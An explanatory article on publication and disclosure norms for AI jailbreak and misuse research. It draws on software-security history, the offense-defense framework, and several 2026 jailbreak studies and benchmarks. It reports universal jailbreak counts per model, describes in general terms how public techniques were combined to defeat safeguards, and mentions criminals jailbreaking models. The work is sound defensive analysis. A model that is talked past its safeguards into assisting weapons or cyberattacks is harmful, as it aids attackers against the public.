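# Publication norms and self-censorship in AI red-teaming and misuse research

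## What are publication norms, and when does withholding become self-censorship?

Publication norms are shared expectations, many of them unwritten, about whether, when, and in how much detail researchers should publish a finding. In AI, they matter most for red-teaming, which is testing an AI system by trying to make it behave harmfully or break its rules, and for misuse research, the study of how people could use AI systems to cause harm and how much the systems would help them. The same results can help defenders repair a system and attackers abuse it.

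A researcher who has found a working jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, has several options. She can publish everything, including the exact prompts, or publish the finding with the dangerous parts removed. She can report it privately to the model's developer, share the details with a few people whose identity and purpose someone has checked, or say nothing. A researcher who anticipates how this would go may also never start the project, which leaves no draft for anyone to find later.

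A single paper can combine these choices. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how well the safeguards of commercial models hold up over long conversations, leaves the successful prompts out of its text and code repository but offers them to researchers who ask. It gave the companies no advance notice, on the ground that the weakness was already common knowledge.

The decision to publish or withhold a jailbreak matters more when the jailbreak works broadly. Anyone who copies a universal jailbreak can use it for a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one unlocks only a specific behaviour.

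### The terms

Red-teaming began in the military and cybersecurity. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues used 26 interviews and observation at three public events to find that, in generative AI, the word mostly means prompting a finished system until it misbehaves. They think this is too narrow, since older forms of red-teaming also examine the organisation around the system. The narrow form affects publication because the tester is usually examining somebody else's product, often through an account that its owner can close.

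Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity uses the term for legitimate biological research that someone could misuse to threaten public health or national security. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups, also applies the term to AI in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021).

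Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first, allowing a limited time for a fix, and then publishing. The embargo is the agreed period during which the finding stays private. In pre-publication review, an employer, developer, venue or government examines a finding before it may be published. A chilling effect occurs when fear of consequences deters people from lawful work or speech, including people nobody has threatened.

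### Telling caution from fear

Readers can't easily tell whether an omission is precautionary withholding or self-censorship. Precautionary withholding means leaving out a detail because the researcher judges that publishing it would cause harm. Self-censorship means leaving out a finding that the researcher thinks should be public, for fear of the reaction. The test is whether the researcher would still withhold the material if no one could punish them for publishing it. Punishment here includes lawsuits, account bans, lost grants, rejected papers and public disputes.

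Suppose a red-teamer gets a model to answer a question about building a weapon. In her paper, she reports that the model answered and how experts graded the answer, but she blacks out the answer itself. This is a precaution, because she thinks a reader could use the answer and would black it out even if she faced no penalty for publishing it.

A second researcher finds that a developer's safeguards fail in a way she believes users should know about. She drops the paper because the developer's terms allow it to close her account, which she needs for her next two projects. She would have published if the developer had guaranteed her access, so this is self-censorship, even if nobody at the company has heard of her.

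A decision to withhold can mix caution with self-censorship. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but declined to release the full version for fear of misuse. OpenAI recounts in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that a student who had built his own replica decided not to release it after talking with researchers, while another group published theirs. The student was being cautious if the arguments persuaded him that release would do harm, but he was censoring himself if he mainly expected established people in his field to think badly of him. The conversation could have given him both reasons and social pressure, and he may not have known how much each influenced him.

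This test is hard to apply because motives mix, nobody can rerun the decision with the threat removed, and only the person who made it can say why they did. That person has an interest in the answer, since "I was being responsible" sounds better than "I was afraid", and complaining about a developer may bring on the reaction the researcher feared. Many authors give no reason. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of papers on AI agents built for hacking, found that 50% of the papers were published without their code, while only 7% explicitly presented this as a security measure. The reasons in the other cases might include caution, fear, commercial secrecy and untidy code.

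Commercial secrecy also complicates the test. A firm would protect its trade secrets even in a world without punishment, so the question alone would lead us to classify its secrecy as precaution. Anyone who answers "yes" must therefore also be asked whether they actually believe that publication would hurt someone. The Partnership on AI conceded in its white paper that outsiders have difficulty distinguishing withholding for safety from the protection of intellectual property. Habit also makes the distinction between precaution and self-censorship harder to draw, because a researcher who has avoided a subject for ten years may have come to believe sincerely that it is too dangerous to publish.

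What a researcher removed is a rough clue to whether they acted from caution or fear of a company's reaction. Cautious researchers tend to remove the details that someone could misuse and keep the conclusion, whereas those who fear the company tend to remove the conclusion, since that is what embarrasses it. But the clue can mislead, because sometimes revealing the conclusion is itself dangerous. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws, warns that announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers an advantage until a fix exists.

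### Where the norms came from

Much of this vocabulary comes from software security, where people had argued over the same choices for years. One camp wanted flaws kept quiet, while the other practised full disclosure, publishing everything about them for anyone to read. The best-known forum for full disclosure was Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. According to a 1999 article from USENIX, the computing association, Bugtraq welcomed "no-holds-barred discussion" of vulnerabilities.

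Both sides had a decent argument. In July 2000 Marcus Ranum, the founder of a security company, told a conference that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning unskilled attackers who run other people's tools. Elias Levy of SecurityFocus, whose mailing list sometimes carried working attack code, argued that this code was often necessary because some vendors would not fix a problem until they saw proof that someone could exploit it. Lemos (2000) reported both views in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, along with the case of a Bulgarian researcher who had just given Microsoft 24 hours' notice before going public.

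He wrote the article in response to a compromise. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October it would publish every vulnerability it received 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch ready. It would not distribute exploits, the code that puts a flaw to use, because in its experience few people benefited from them compared with the number harmed by attackers who used them. It could publish sooner if attackers were already exploiting the flaw, or later if the fix required changes to an established standard. Under this policy, vendors could not delay publication indefinitely, and the public notice would not give attackers instructions for using the flaw.

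People first called this kind of arrangement "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's guide *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains why the group prefers "coordinated". Vendors think it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, and finders think it irresponsible to patch slowly, so the meaning of "responsible" depends on who is speaking. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* also distinguishes the two processes. Under responsible disclosure, the finder sets a timetable and the vendor adapts to it, while under coordinated disclosure the two negotiate. Negotiation gives the vendor a say over the date, and in AI the vendor often also decides whether the finder keeps an account.

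Software security's disclosure norms have never fit AI perfectly. The Partnership on AI points out on its publication norms project page that a software bug has an owner who can fix it, whereas nobody can patch the weakness that realistic fake video exploits, because it lies in human eyesight. A jailbreak of one company's model fits the software pattern well enough. But if researchers find that language models in general make some kind of fraud cheaper, there is nobody obvious to notify, and an embargo on the finding would have no natural end.

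AI's first large experiment with withholding concerned a model, whereas software security had been debating the disclosure of flaws. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed fake news articles, impersonation, abusive content and phishing among the company's worries about GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, calling the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and saying it was not sure the decision was right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) replied that, whatever the merits of withholding, the "release strategy" could have been much better, and objected to hinting at dangers without supporting evidence.

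OpenAI then settled on staged release, publishing larger versions over time and watching what happened after each. The first version was 8% of the size of the full one, according to MIT Technology Review. A medium model followed in May, a larger one in August and the complete model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the unreleased version under agreements with the company. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had also adopted staged release.

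It is hard to say whether the staged release of GPT-2 helped. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it admitted that it could not see every threat, and one partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. The lack of observed misuse could also mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging the release did little good because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

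For some years companies did not follow this precedent. As The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes, they instead tested a model, added safeguards and then released it. In 2026 Anthropic returned to withholding and limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to defensive security work by eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations. The years in between matter more for red-teamers. When the public can use a model and only its safeguards prevent misuse, the sensitive information is how to defeat those safeguards, and an outsider may well be the one who has it.

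The Partnership on AI took up the general question in 2019, with OpenAI among its collaborators, and published six recommendations in May 2021:

- Researchers should state in their papers what the work contributes and why they did it, what consequences it might have, and how much computing power it used.
- Researchers should make discussion of those consequences a normal part of working life.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences early, while a project can still change.
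- Research leaders should commend people who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how seriously authors have engaged with consequences.
- Conferences and journals should send risky papers to a separate panel with its own expertise.

For a paper that such a panel finds dangerous but otherwise good, the Partnership suggests redaction, staged release or sharing code only with vetted people, and it wants these measures kept for rare cases. These recommendations are not binding. The Partnership also recognized that its advice could lead authors to disclose fewer risks if panels judged papers by those disclosures, so it urged venues not to rely on the authors' account alone.

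### Five sources of constraint

The pressures on a researcher who is deciding what to publish come from law, contract, employer, publication venue and informal pressure.

Law is the bluntest constraint on publication. In the United States, information about nuclear weapons is "born secret," meaning that it is classified from the start and can be released only after a formal evaluation. Most AI findings fall well outside any such rule, and testers more commonly worry about being sued over how they gained access to a system. A safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules, addresses that worry.

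Contractual restrictions on publication can come from terms of service, licences, non-disclosure agreements and the confidentiality terms of bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. These restrictions can cover results as well as methods. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, publishes each system's overall grade in its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) but withholds the specific attacks and the code. The makers of the eight systems could have blocked publication of their grades only where a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking. None did, but all eight systems were models whose weights anyone can download.

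An employer can review a paper before publication and ask for changes that readers will never know about. The Partnership on AI lists good reasons for internal review, including a better understanding of the risks, but notes that a cautious organisation may refuse to publish safe and useful work because refusing seems safer. It raises the idea that authors should disclose corporate edits to their papers, but doesn't work out how to enforce this.

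Publication venues can reject a paper on ethical grounds, or hold it in review until a rival publishes first. They can also press researchers to disclose more. In one of the Partnership's hypothetical cases, a team withholds its training data for safety and then loses its place at a conference that requires all data to be public.

Informal pressure is any influence on publication that does not come from a rule. It includes the displeasure of funders, clients and colleagues, and the prospect of a public backlash. It also includes informal state pressure, meaning requests, warnings or signals from officials that influence publication without legally binding the researcher. Cryptographers and pathogen researchers met this kind of pressure in earlier decades. A researcher who has only heard that an official or a company "would rather she didn't" publish has to guess what is acceptable, whereas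 under a clear prohibition she would know what she may not print. If a wrong guess could have serious consequences for her, she will withhold much that would have been acceptable.

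## Does publishing an attack help attackers or defenders more?

A researcher who withholds a finding as a precaution is predicting that publication would help people who want to misuse AI more than it would help those trying to stop them. If that prediction is wrong, withholding the finding leaves everyone less safe. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), written after the argument over GPT-2, sets out what determines which group benefits more. It deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a finding could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

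### What each side gains from a paper

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered its findings themselves or heard them from other attackers. A state that runs disinformation campaigns, for example, may employ researchers who could do the same work. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against reasoning only from the most capable attacker, since many others have less talent and less computing power.

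Researchers often add that somebody else will publish soon, or that most of the idea is already in the literature. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should ignore both points and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That would rule out *ADVERSA*'s reason for skipping advance notice, which was that the weakness was common knowledge. Their rule makes sense while a field can still keep something secret, because without it each author can use the others as an excuse. It is less convincing for a technique that has been on public forums for years, because the field can't withdraw it and one more paper changes little for attackers.

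Attackers must also be able to use what they read. They have to find the research and understand it, and they may need a lot of money, equipment or further knowledge to act on it. Some defensive research helps attackers too, since the design of a detector can show them how to avoid it.

Together, these considerations imply that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not skilled enough to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what the researcher releases. Working code brings in people with little skill, while a scientific insight without code mostly helps capable people who had narrowly missed discovering it. Leaving out the code or the prompts therefore reduces the number of people a paper could help to do harm, even if an expert could reconstruct what is missing.

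As with attackers, the benefit to defenders depends on whether they already had the knowledge and whether they can use it. Defenders learn nothing from a warning about a single obvious danger, but learning about one flaw among many hidden ones is valuable. The benefit also depends on how many more people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to distribute it to everyone who needs it. A website's owner can change its code for all visitors at once, while replacing a type of lock requires visiting every building that has one.

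### Why software is a special case

Almost all of these points favor publishing software flaws. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy gives less protection. Shevlane and Dafoe think this makes a reasonable case for publishing software flaws after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

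The case for publishing is weaker in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He said no simple and fully effective remedy existed short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing such findings is routine in computer security, the field he came from. The case is weaker still in nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone protect against a nuclear weapon.

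Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much of AI is more like locks than software, because AI misuse often exploits how people deal with one another. Shortly before they wrote, criminals had used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. People's habit of recognising each other by voice is hard to patch, and so is the eyesight that fake video deceives. Automatic detectors may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them, and screening phone calls for artificial voices could require surveillance of everyone's conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases" in AI, and more often than in computer security.

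This conclusion is based on examples of AI capabilities that criminals use against the public, such as generating fluent text and cloning voices. A jailbreak of one company's model is more like a software flaw, so whether the presumption in favour of disclosure applies depends mostly on how well the company can fix the jailbreak.

Software is also a less reassuring precedent than it was in 2020. The usual 90-day embargo rests on four assumptions: that probably no one else has found the flaw, that any rival finders will be slow, that the vendor has a head start, and that attackers need time to exploit a flaw after the patch ships. The Decoder reports that Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, thinks AI has invalidated all four. The last used to be sound. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. AI models can now do this in hours, according to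 The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed, then attack users who have not yet updated.

The developer of a hosted model, which runs on the company's own computers and which users reach over the internet, largely avoids this problem. It doesn't have to send the fix to anyone, so attackers cannot analyze it and users don't have to install it.

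### How quickly can a developer block a jailbreak?

Developers of hosted models can use separate programs, called classifiers, to screen what users ask or what the model answers. When a new jailbreak appears, the developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a developer could block a jailbreaking strategy after seeing only one successful example of it. They tested six known strategies on three language models, each with a classifier screening its input. For each strategy, they had another language model write many imitations of the example, then retrained the classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests. The strategies' success rate fell by 99.6% on average, and by 93.6% for variants that the classifier had not seen. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

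This was a benchmark rather than a live product, so it doesn't measure how long a company would take. It also assumes someone notices the first success and recognises it as a jailbreak. But if one example is enough, a private report is as useful for the classifier as a public one, and on this evidence a developer willing to act doesn't need publication to learn what to block.

Google is more pessimistic about fixes. In October 2025, it left jailbreaks out of its AI bug bounty, saying that a bounty was the wrong format for problems with a model's content, and asked people to report them through its products (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote Google's explanation that fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They dispute this, arguing that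 some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

Google gave more of its reasoning in an earlier post, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. It said that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model and that fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible". A problem can also disappear and come back as the company changes a model's training, so a fix that worked when someone checked it may later fail. About one in six of the 140-odd reports on Google's generative AI products had led to a mitigation. That figure is little evidence about jailbreaks, which were outside the scheme.

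Google and Barton-Cooper and Gleave could both be right, because Google is talking about all the jailbreaks a model might have, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave are talking about one class at a time. The most useful evidence on how well blocking jailbreaks one class at a time works in real products is a test that FAR.AI ran in July 2026, though Gleave co-authored it and is a party to the dispute.

### FAR.AI's test of public techniques

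Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard*, most of them adapted from published papers, public code, and hobbyist forums and chat servers. They combined these into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, and tested them on the flagship models of four companies. The requests covered five areas of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The team called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one area, so a "universal" jailbreak might work only for cyberattacks, for example.

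| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. The team graded answers for specificity and relevance but did not check whether they were correct. A human check of 600 sampled attempts found that the automatic graders missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failures as jailbreaks, so the true counts may be higher. A count of zero does not mean that a model is secure. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt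 to the model's replies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations of techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Both sets drew on the same techniques, but the expert knew which ones to combine, and many attackers would not. A paper that only adds another technique therefore probably helps an attacker less than a paper that explains which techniques are worth combining, even if the second paper contains nothing new.

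The test is also relevant to the dispute over fixes. Timm and colleagues rewrote public prompts because they expected exact copies to do poorly, since developers patch the ones that circulate widely. They found that the underlying mechanism carries over. As Google's remarks suggest, a developer that blocks only the wording in a report will soon face the same weakness again. But two companies withstood every combination in the test, and FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that every weakness it found belongs to a known class for which defences already exist.

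According to the same post, the strongest safeguards took "more than a year of steady investment" to build. This partly supports Google, since a company that already has good classifiers can probably extend them to a new class of attack quickly, while a company without them has a long project ahead. But that seems a weak reason to turn reports away, because a company still building its classifiers needs examples most.

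Developers sometimes improve their safeguards a great deal. Speaking for the UK AI Security Institute in *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said his team had broken every system it tested, but that the effort needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. In a case that did not involve jailbreaks, FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would readily try to persuade people of extremist views. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, newer models from all three companies did this far less, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. The companies may have been working on the problem anyway.

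At other times a developer may be able to close a gap but choose not to. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes a flaw that let users turn Claude against computer networks. It was still open weeks after the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about it. Closing it might stop some hackers, but it could also stop companies from testing their own defences with Claude. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework can account for this, since taking a useful tool away from defenders is a serious drawback of a fix.

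### Models that nobody can recall

A company cannot patch a model centrally once it has released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because people keep their copies. The company can train a safer successor, but it cannot make anyone switch, and an attacker has good reason to stay with the old version.

Publishing a jailbreak for such a model helps defenders much less. It may improve the next release, and it warns businesses that were thinking of using the current one. Attackers also gain less, because they can remove the safeguards altogether. The Star reports that anyone can now do this to an open model with little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the paper that a task that had been very complicated a year earlier could now be done on a phone. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed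 ones.

Publishing an attack can help attackers a lot when the same method also works on hosted models, or when the finding concerns what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. In either case, defenders have no patch to offer.

### Do attackers use published research?

People use jailbreaks to cause harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains members in jailbreaking so they can repair weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. They also cite reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. The Star describes Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies, but does not explain how they got around the safeguards.

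Neither article traces any of these cases to a research paper. Using them as evidence that papers help attackers would require showing where the attackers learned their methods. That would be hard even if a method came from a paper, since it might pass through a forum and be rewritten several times before a criminal used it. FAR.AI's team adapted public material and got past the safeguards of two flagship models, which shows that criminals could do the same. The result doesn't show that they do, or distinguish what came from papers from what came from hobbyists.

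The Star reports, however, that some people who discover a jailbreak keep it secret so they can use it before AI companies close the loophole. This is some evidence that publishing helps defenders, since people who want to use a jailbreak on a hosted model evidently think disclosure would hurt them.

### A worked example on timing

Researchers usually choose when to publish as well as whether to publish, and the effect of a delay depends a lot on what the developer does in the meantime. The following numbers are invented.

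Suppose a few attackers already know a jailbreak and together misuse it once a day. If a researcher finds it and publishes at once, misuse rises to 10 times a day, but the embarrassed developer ships a fix on day 7. If she reports it privately, misuse stays at once a day, and a developer that takes the report seriously but doesn't hurry ships a fix on day 30. If the developer ignores her, misuse continues at once a day for the whole year.

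| What happens | Misuses a day | Days until it stops | Total misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | 10 | 7 | 70 |
| Private report, developer acts | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Private report, developer ignores it | 1 | 365 | 365 |

A private report is the best choice if the developer acts and the worst if it doesn't, and the researcher has to decide before she knows which will happen. If the developer acts with probability *p*, a private report leads on average to 30*p* + 365(1 − *p*) misuses. This is below 70 only if *p* is greater than about 0.88, so she would need to be more than about 88% confident that the developer will act to choose a private report.

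Now suppose she reports privately but says that she will publish after 45 days whatever happens, the deadline CERT/CC chose for software in 2000. If the developer ignores her, there are 45 misuses before publication and 70 after it, or 115 in all, assuming as before that publicity gets a fix within a week. The average is then 30*p* + 115(1 − *p*), so a private report leads to fewer misuses than immediate publication whenever *p* is greater than about 0.53. The deadline limits the misuse that results if she wrongly trusts the developer. It probably also raises *p*, since it gives the developer a reason to hurry.

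Researchers have little evidence to base *p* on. Futurism reported that two researchers who warned of a universal jailbreak got "underwhelming" replies or none. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that neither the public nor policymakers can see how quickly companies respond, and they want an independent body to publish how long companies take to fix each model. Researchers could then use a company's record to estimate *p* and decide how long to embargo their findings.

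The example's result depends on its assumptions, and Shevlane and Dafoe's factors show which ones could change it. If no attacker knows the jailbreak, keeping it secret does no harm until somebody finds it, and publication causes all of the harm. If attackers already share it widely, publication might raise misuse only from 9 cases a day to 10, and waiting 30 days for a fix would be worse than publishing. The calculation also gives every case of misuse equal weight, which is wrong when one of them might involve a chemical weapon.

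A deadline is also the wrong choice when no fix is possible. If a model's weights are already public and nothing the developer does can stop the misuse, the same numbers give 365 misuses in the year if the attack stays unpublished. Publishing on day 45 leads to 45 misuses before that date and 3,200 in the 320 days after it.

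## What do researchers publish and what do they hold back?

The ethics statement at the end of a jailbreak paper is often the only public record of what its authors withheld and why. Authors write these statements for reviewers who may be able to reject the paper on ethical grounds, so authors have one more reason to present an omission as a precaution. Readers can compare the statement with what was released, and three papers from 2026 show how much the two can differ.

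In *ADVERSA*, independent researcher Harry Owiredu-Ashley tests three commercial models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, present a program that builds jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* grades eight models whose weights are public.

| | *ADVERSA* | Wang and colleagues | *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* |
|---|---|---|---|
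| Did the developers get notice? | No, the author judged the weakness already known | Yes: OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic | Yes, on the terms of MLCommons' benchmarking policy |
| How long before publication? | Not applicable | Notice on 21 January 2026, process still open when the authors submitted the paper | No interval stated |
| Prompts | Successful ones withheld | Templates published without the harmful requests | Withheld |
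| Code | Published, with the attacking model | Published | Withheld |
| Models' answers | Conflicting statements | Encrypted | Withheld |
| Who can see the rest? | Researchers who ask the author | The paper's reviewers | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers |

Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact wording of his successful prompts because he thought it could give attackers practical help. If it could, the wording would also have helped Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but he didn't send it to them. He was probably right that the companies knew of the general weakness. They may not have known that these particular prompts worked on their current models, and Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a single example can be enough to train a classifier. Reporting may be difficult, though, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave think researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies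 about jailbreaks.

He also withheld the descriptions of two of his five test tasks, one involving malicious code and the other privacy. The models refused both, and all four of his successful jailbreaks came on the three tasks he describes. The withheld tasks may be more dangerous in themselves, but they account for six of the 15 conversations, and readers can't judge how impressive the refusals were without knowing the requests.

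It is unclear whether Owiredu-Ashley released the models' answers. He lists conversation logs among the materials he released, but he writes in his ethics section that the generated content "was not distributed".

Wang and colleagues sent technical reports to the four companies before submitting their paper. That process was still "ongoing" at submission, but the paper already linked to a repository that they call publicly available. They mention no embargo in their statement, and nothing in it suggests that publication depended on a fix.

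### Can readers rebuild what the authors removed?

Wang and colleagues call their published templates "desensitized" because they replaced each harmful request with a placeholder. This removes the part an attacker is most likely to have already, since someone who wants help with a crime knows what to ask for but lacks a way to get the question past the safeguards. The same repository contains a set of harmful requests adapted from a public benchmark. Encrypting the models' answers probably does more good, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be harmful no matter who obtained it or how.

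*ADVERSA* has a similar gap. It omits the prompts, but Owiredu-Ashley released the language model he trained to write such prompts, so a reader with enough computing power could generate new ones. He ran it on four high-end data-centre processors, a requirement that would deter a casual user but not an organised group. The model was also a mediocre attacker that succeeded in four of 15 conversations and sometimes refused to attack.

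FAR.AI succeeded with adapted public techniques, which suggests that omitting a prompt's wording doesn't stop an expert who can read the method section, though it may stop people who would only copy and paste.

Withholding a prompt helps most before the developer has fixed the problem. Once a hosted model blocks a prompt, publishing it adds little danger, although someone might adapt it. Authors could therefore withhold prompts until the fix and then publish them so that other researchers can check the work. This wouldn't work for a model with public weights, because the developer can't patch it.

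MLCommons was stricter. It named broad categories of attack but kept secret how it transformed the test requests, so readers can't rebuild much of the method or repeat the test.

### What the omissions cost

If another team repeats Owiredu-Ashley's test and every model refuses, the companies may have fixed the weakness, the team may have written worse prompts, or the original result may have been luck. Luck is a serious possibility because he ran each task only once on each model, and he warns against treating any of his percentages as a stable property of a model. With the original prompts, the team could at least rule out worse prompts as the explanation.

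Withholding the models' answers also prevents other researchers from checking the grading. MLCommons used a group of language models to judge whether each answer was safe. It reports that this judge passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, even if every answer were safe, but the published rate of unsafe answers under attack is 18.65%.

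The two figures can't both describe the same set of answers. MLCommons may have measured the judge's errors on unusually difficult examples, or the error rates may not apply to the way it calculated the final scores. Someone with the answers and the judge's settings could probably resolve the discrepancy in an afternoon, but MLCommons allows only authorised reviewers to see them.

Leaving out the names of models makes published results less useful to the public. MLCommons' earlier jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5 from October 2025, had anonymised results and no public leaderboard. This followed its policy for benchmarks still in development, which was to test open-weight models and remove their names from the report. A business choosing a model could learn that jailbreaks were a general problem, but not which product to avoid.

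Version 1.0 reports that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 7.57 percentage points across all eight models. The increase averaged about 21 points for the three smallest models, which leaves an average close to zero for the five larger ones. The overall figure would badly mislead someone considering a small model.

Naming the models tested can also mislead readers. In *ADVERSA*, Claude Opus 4.6 was jailbroken in two of its five conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each. A headline could report that one company's model was twice as easy to jailbreak as its rivals, when the difference was a single conversation. Gemini also faced fewer attacks, because the attacking model refused to write three of them. Owiredu-Ashley explains this, but more people will see the percentages than the limitations section. FAR.AI's much larger test, announced in *Introducing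 the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives buyers a much better basis for comparison.

### How MLCommons decides what to publish

In June 2026 MLCommons published a statement on disclosure called *The patch model is breaking* and a new version of its benchmarking policy. Its jailbreak benchmark cites both and shows how the organisation applies its approach.

MLCommons argues that a benchmark differs from a report of a software flaw because it publicly compares products instead of describing one defect. A developer can't patch a comparison, so MLCommons has no fix to wait for before publishing. It instead decides how much detail to release about each kind of result, giving broad results to everyone and detailed evidence to approved reviewers.

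MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. For each category of harm, it asked how severe and widespread the damage could be and whether anyone could undo it. It also asked whether the content had any lawful use, whether attackers mainly lacked information or lacked materials, and how sophisticated they were likely to be.

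MLCommons expects to publish different levels of detail for the two categories that received the closest scrutiny. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models it tests, because the worst outcome would be catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge helps hold attackers back. For child sexual exploitation material, it plans to publish results for each model in future, even though the material has no lawful use, because child-safety experts advised that these results would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

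This distinction is sensible. A grade for each model shows people which products need attention without revealing any abusive material. For weapons, MLCommons judged that even a grade could be too useful to someone who wants to cause harm, since it might show them which model is most likely to help.

For now, MLCommons publishes no category results for individual models. A member organisation proposed that results this sensitive should appear only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. It can't yet meet that condition, because the judge makes too many mistakes and each category began with only 24 test requests. MLCommons is withholding numbers it doesn't trust, which is ordinary scientific caution rather than self-censorship or a precaution against misuse, though a company facing a bad grade would also welcome the decision.

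The quality of outside scrutiny depends on who can see the full evidence. MLCommons promises to give authorised auditors and trusted researchers access. So far, a member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons built the attacks, which is better than no review, though a member is not a complete outsider. MLCommons also consulted outside experts on its plans before publication and contributed to work on an international standard that covers disclosure.

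Developers have some influence over which results appear. When MLCommons announced its first benchmarking policy, it promised developers notice and a practice test, and said it was balancing this against the need for timely results. In its separate benchmark of ordinary safety, which doesn't use jailbreaks, MLCommons lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that it left out because the companies had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results. Publishing that list is a useful compromise because it tells readers that the companies objected, though not how their models performed.

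### What conferences require

Security conferences have become stricter about ethics, partly because researchers often give too little thought to the harm a paper can do. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests they may simply be unaware of this harm.

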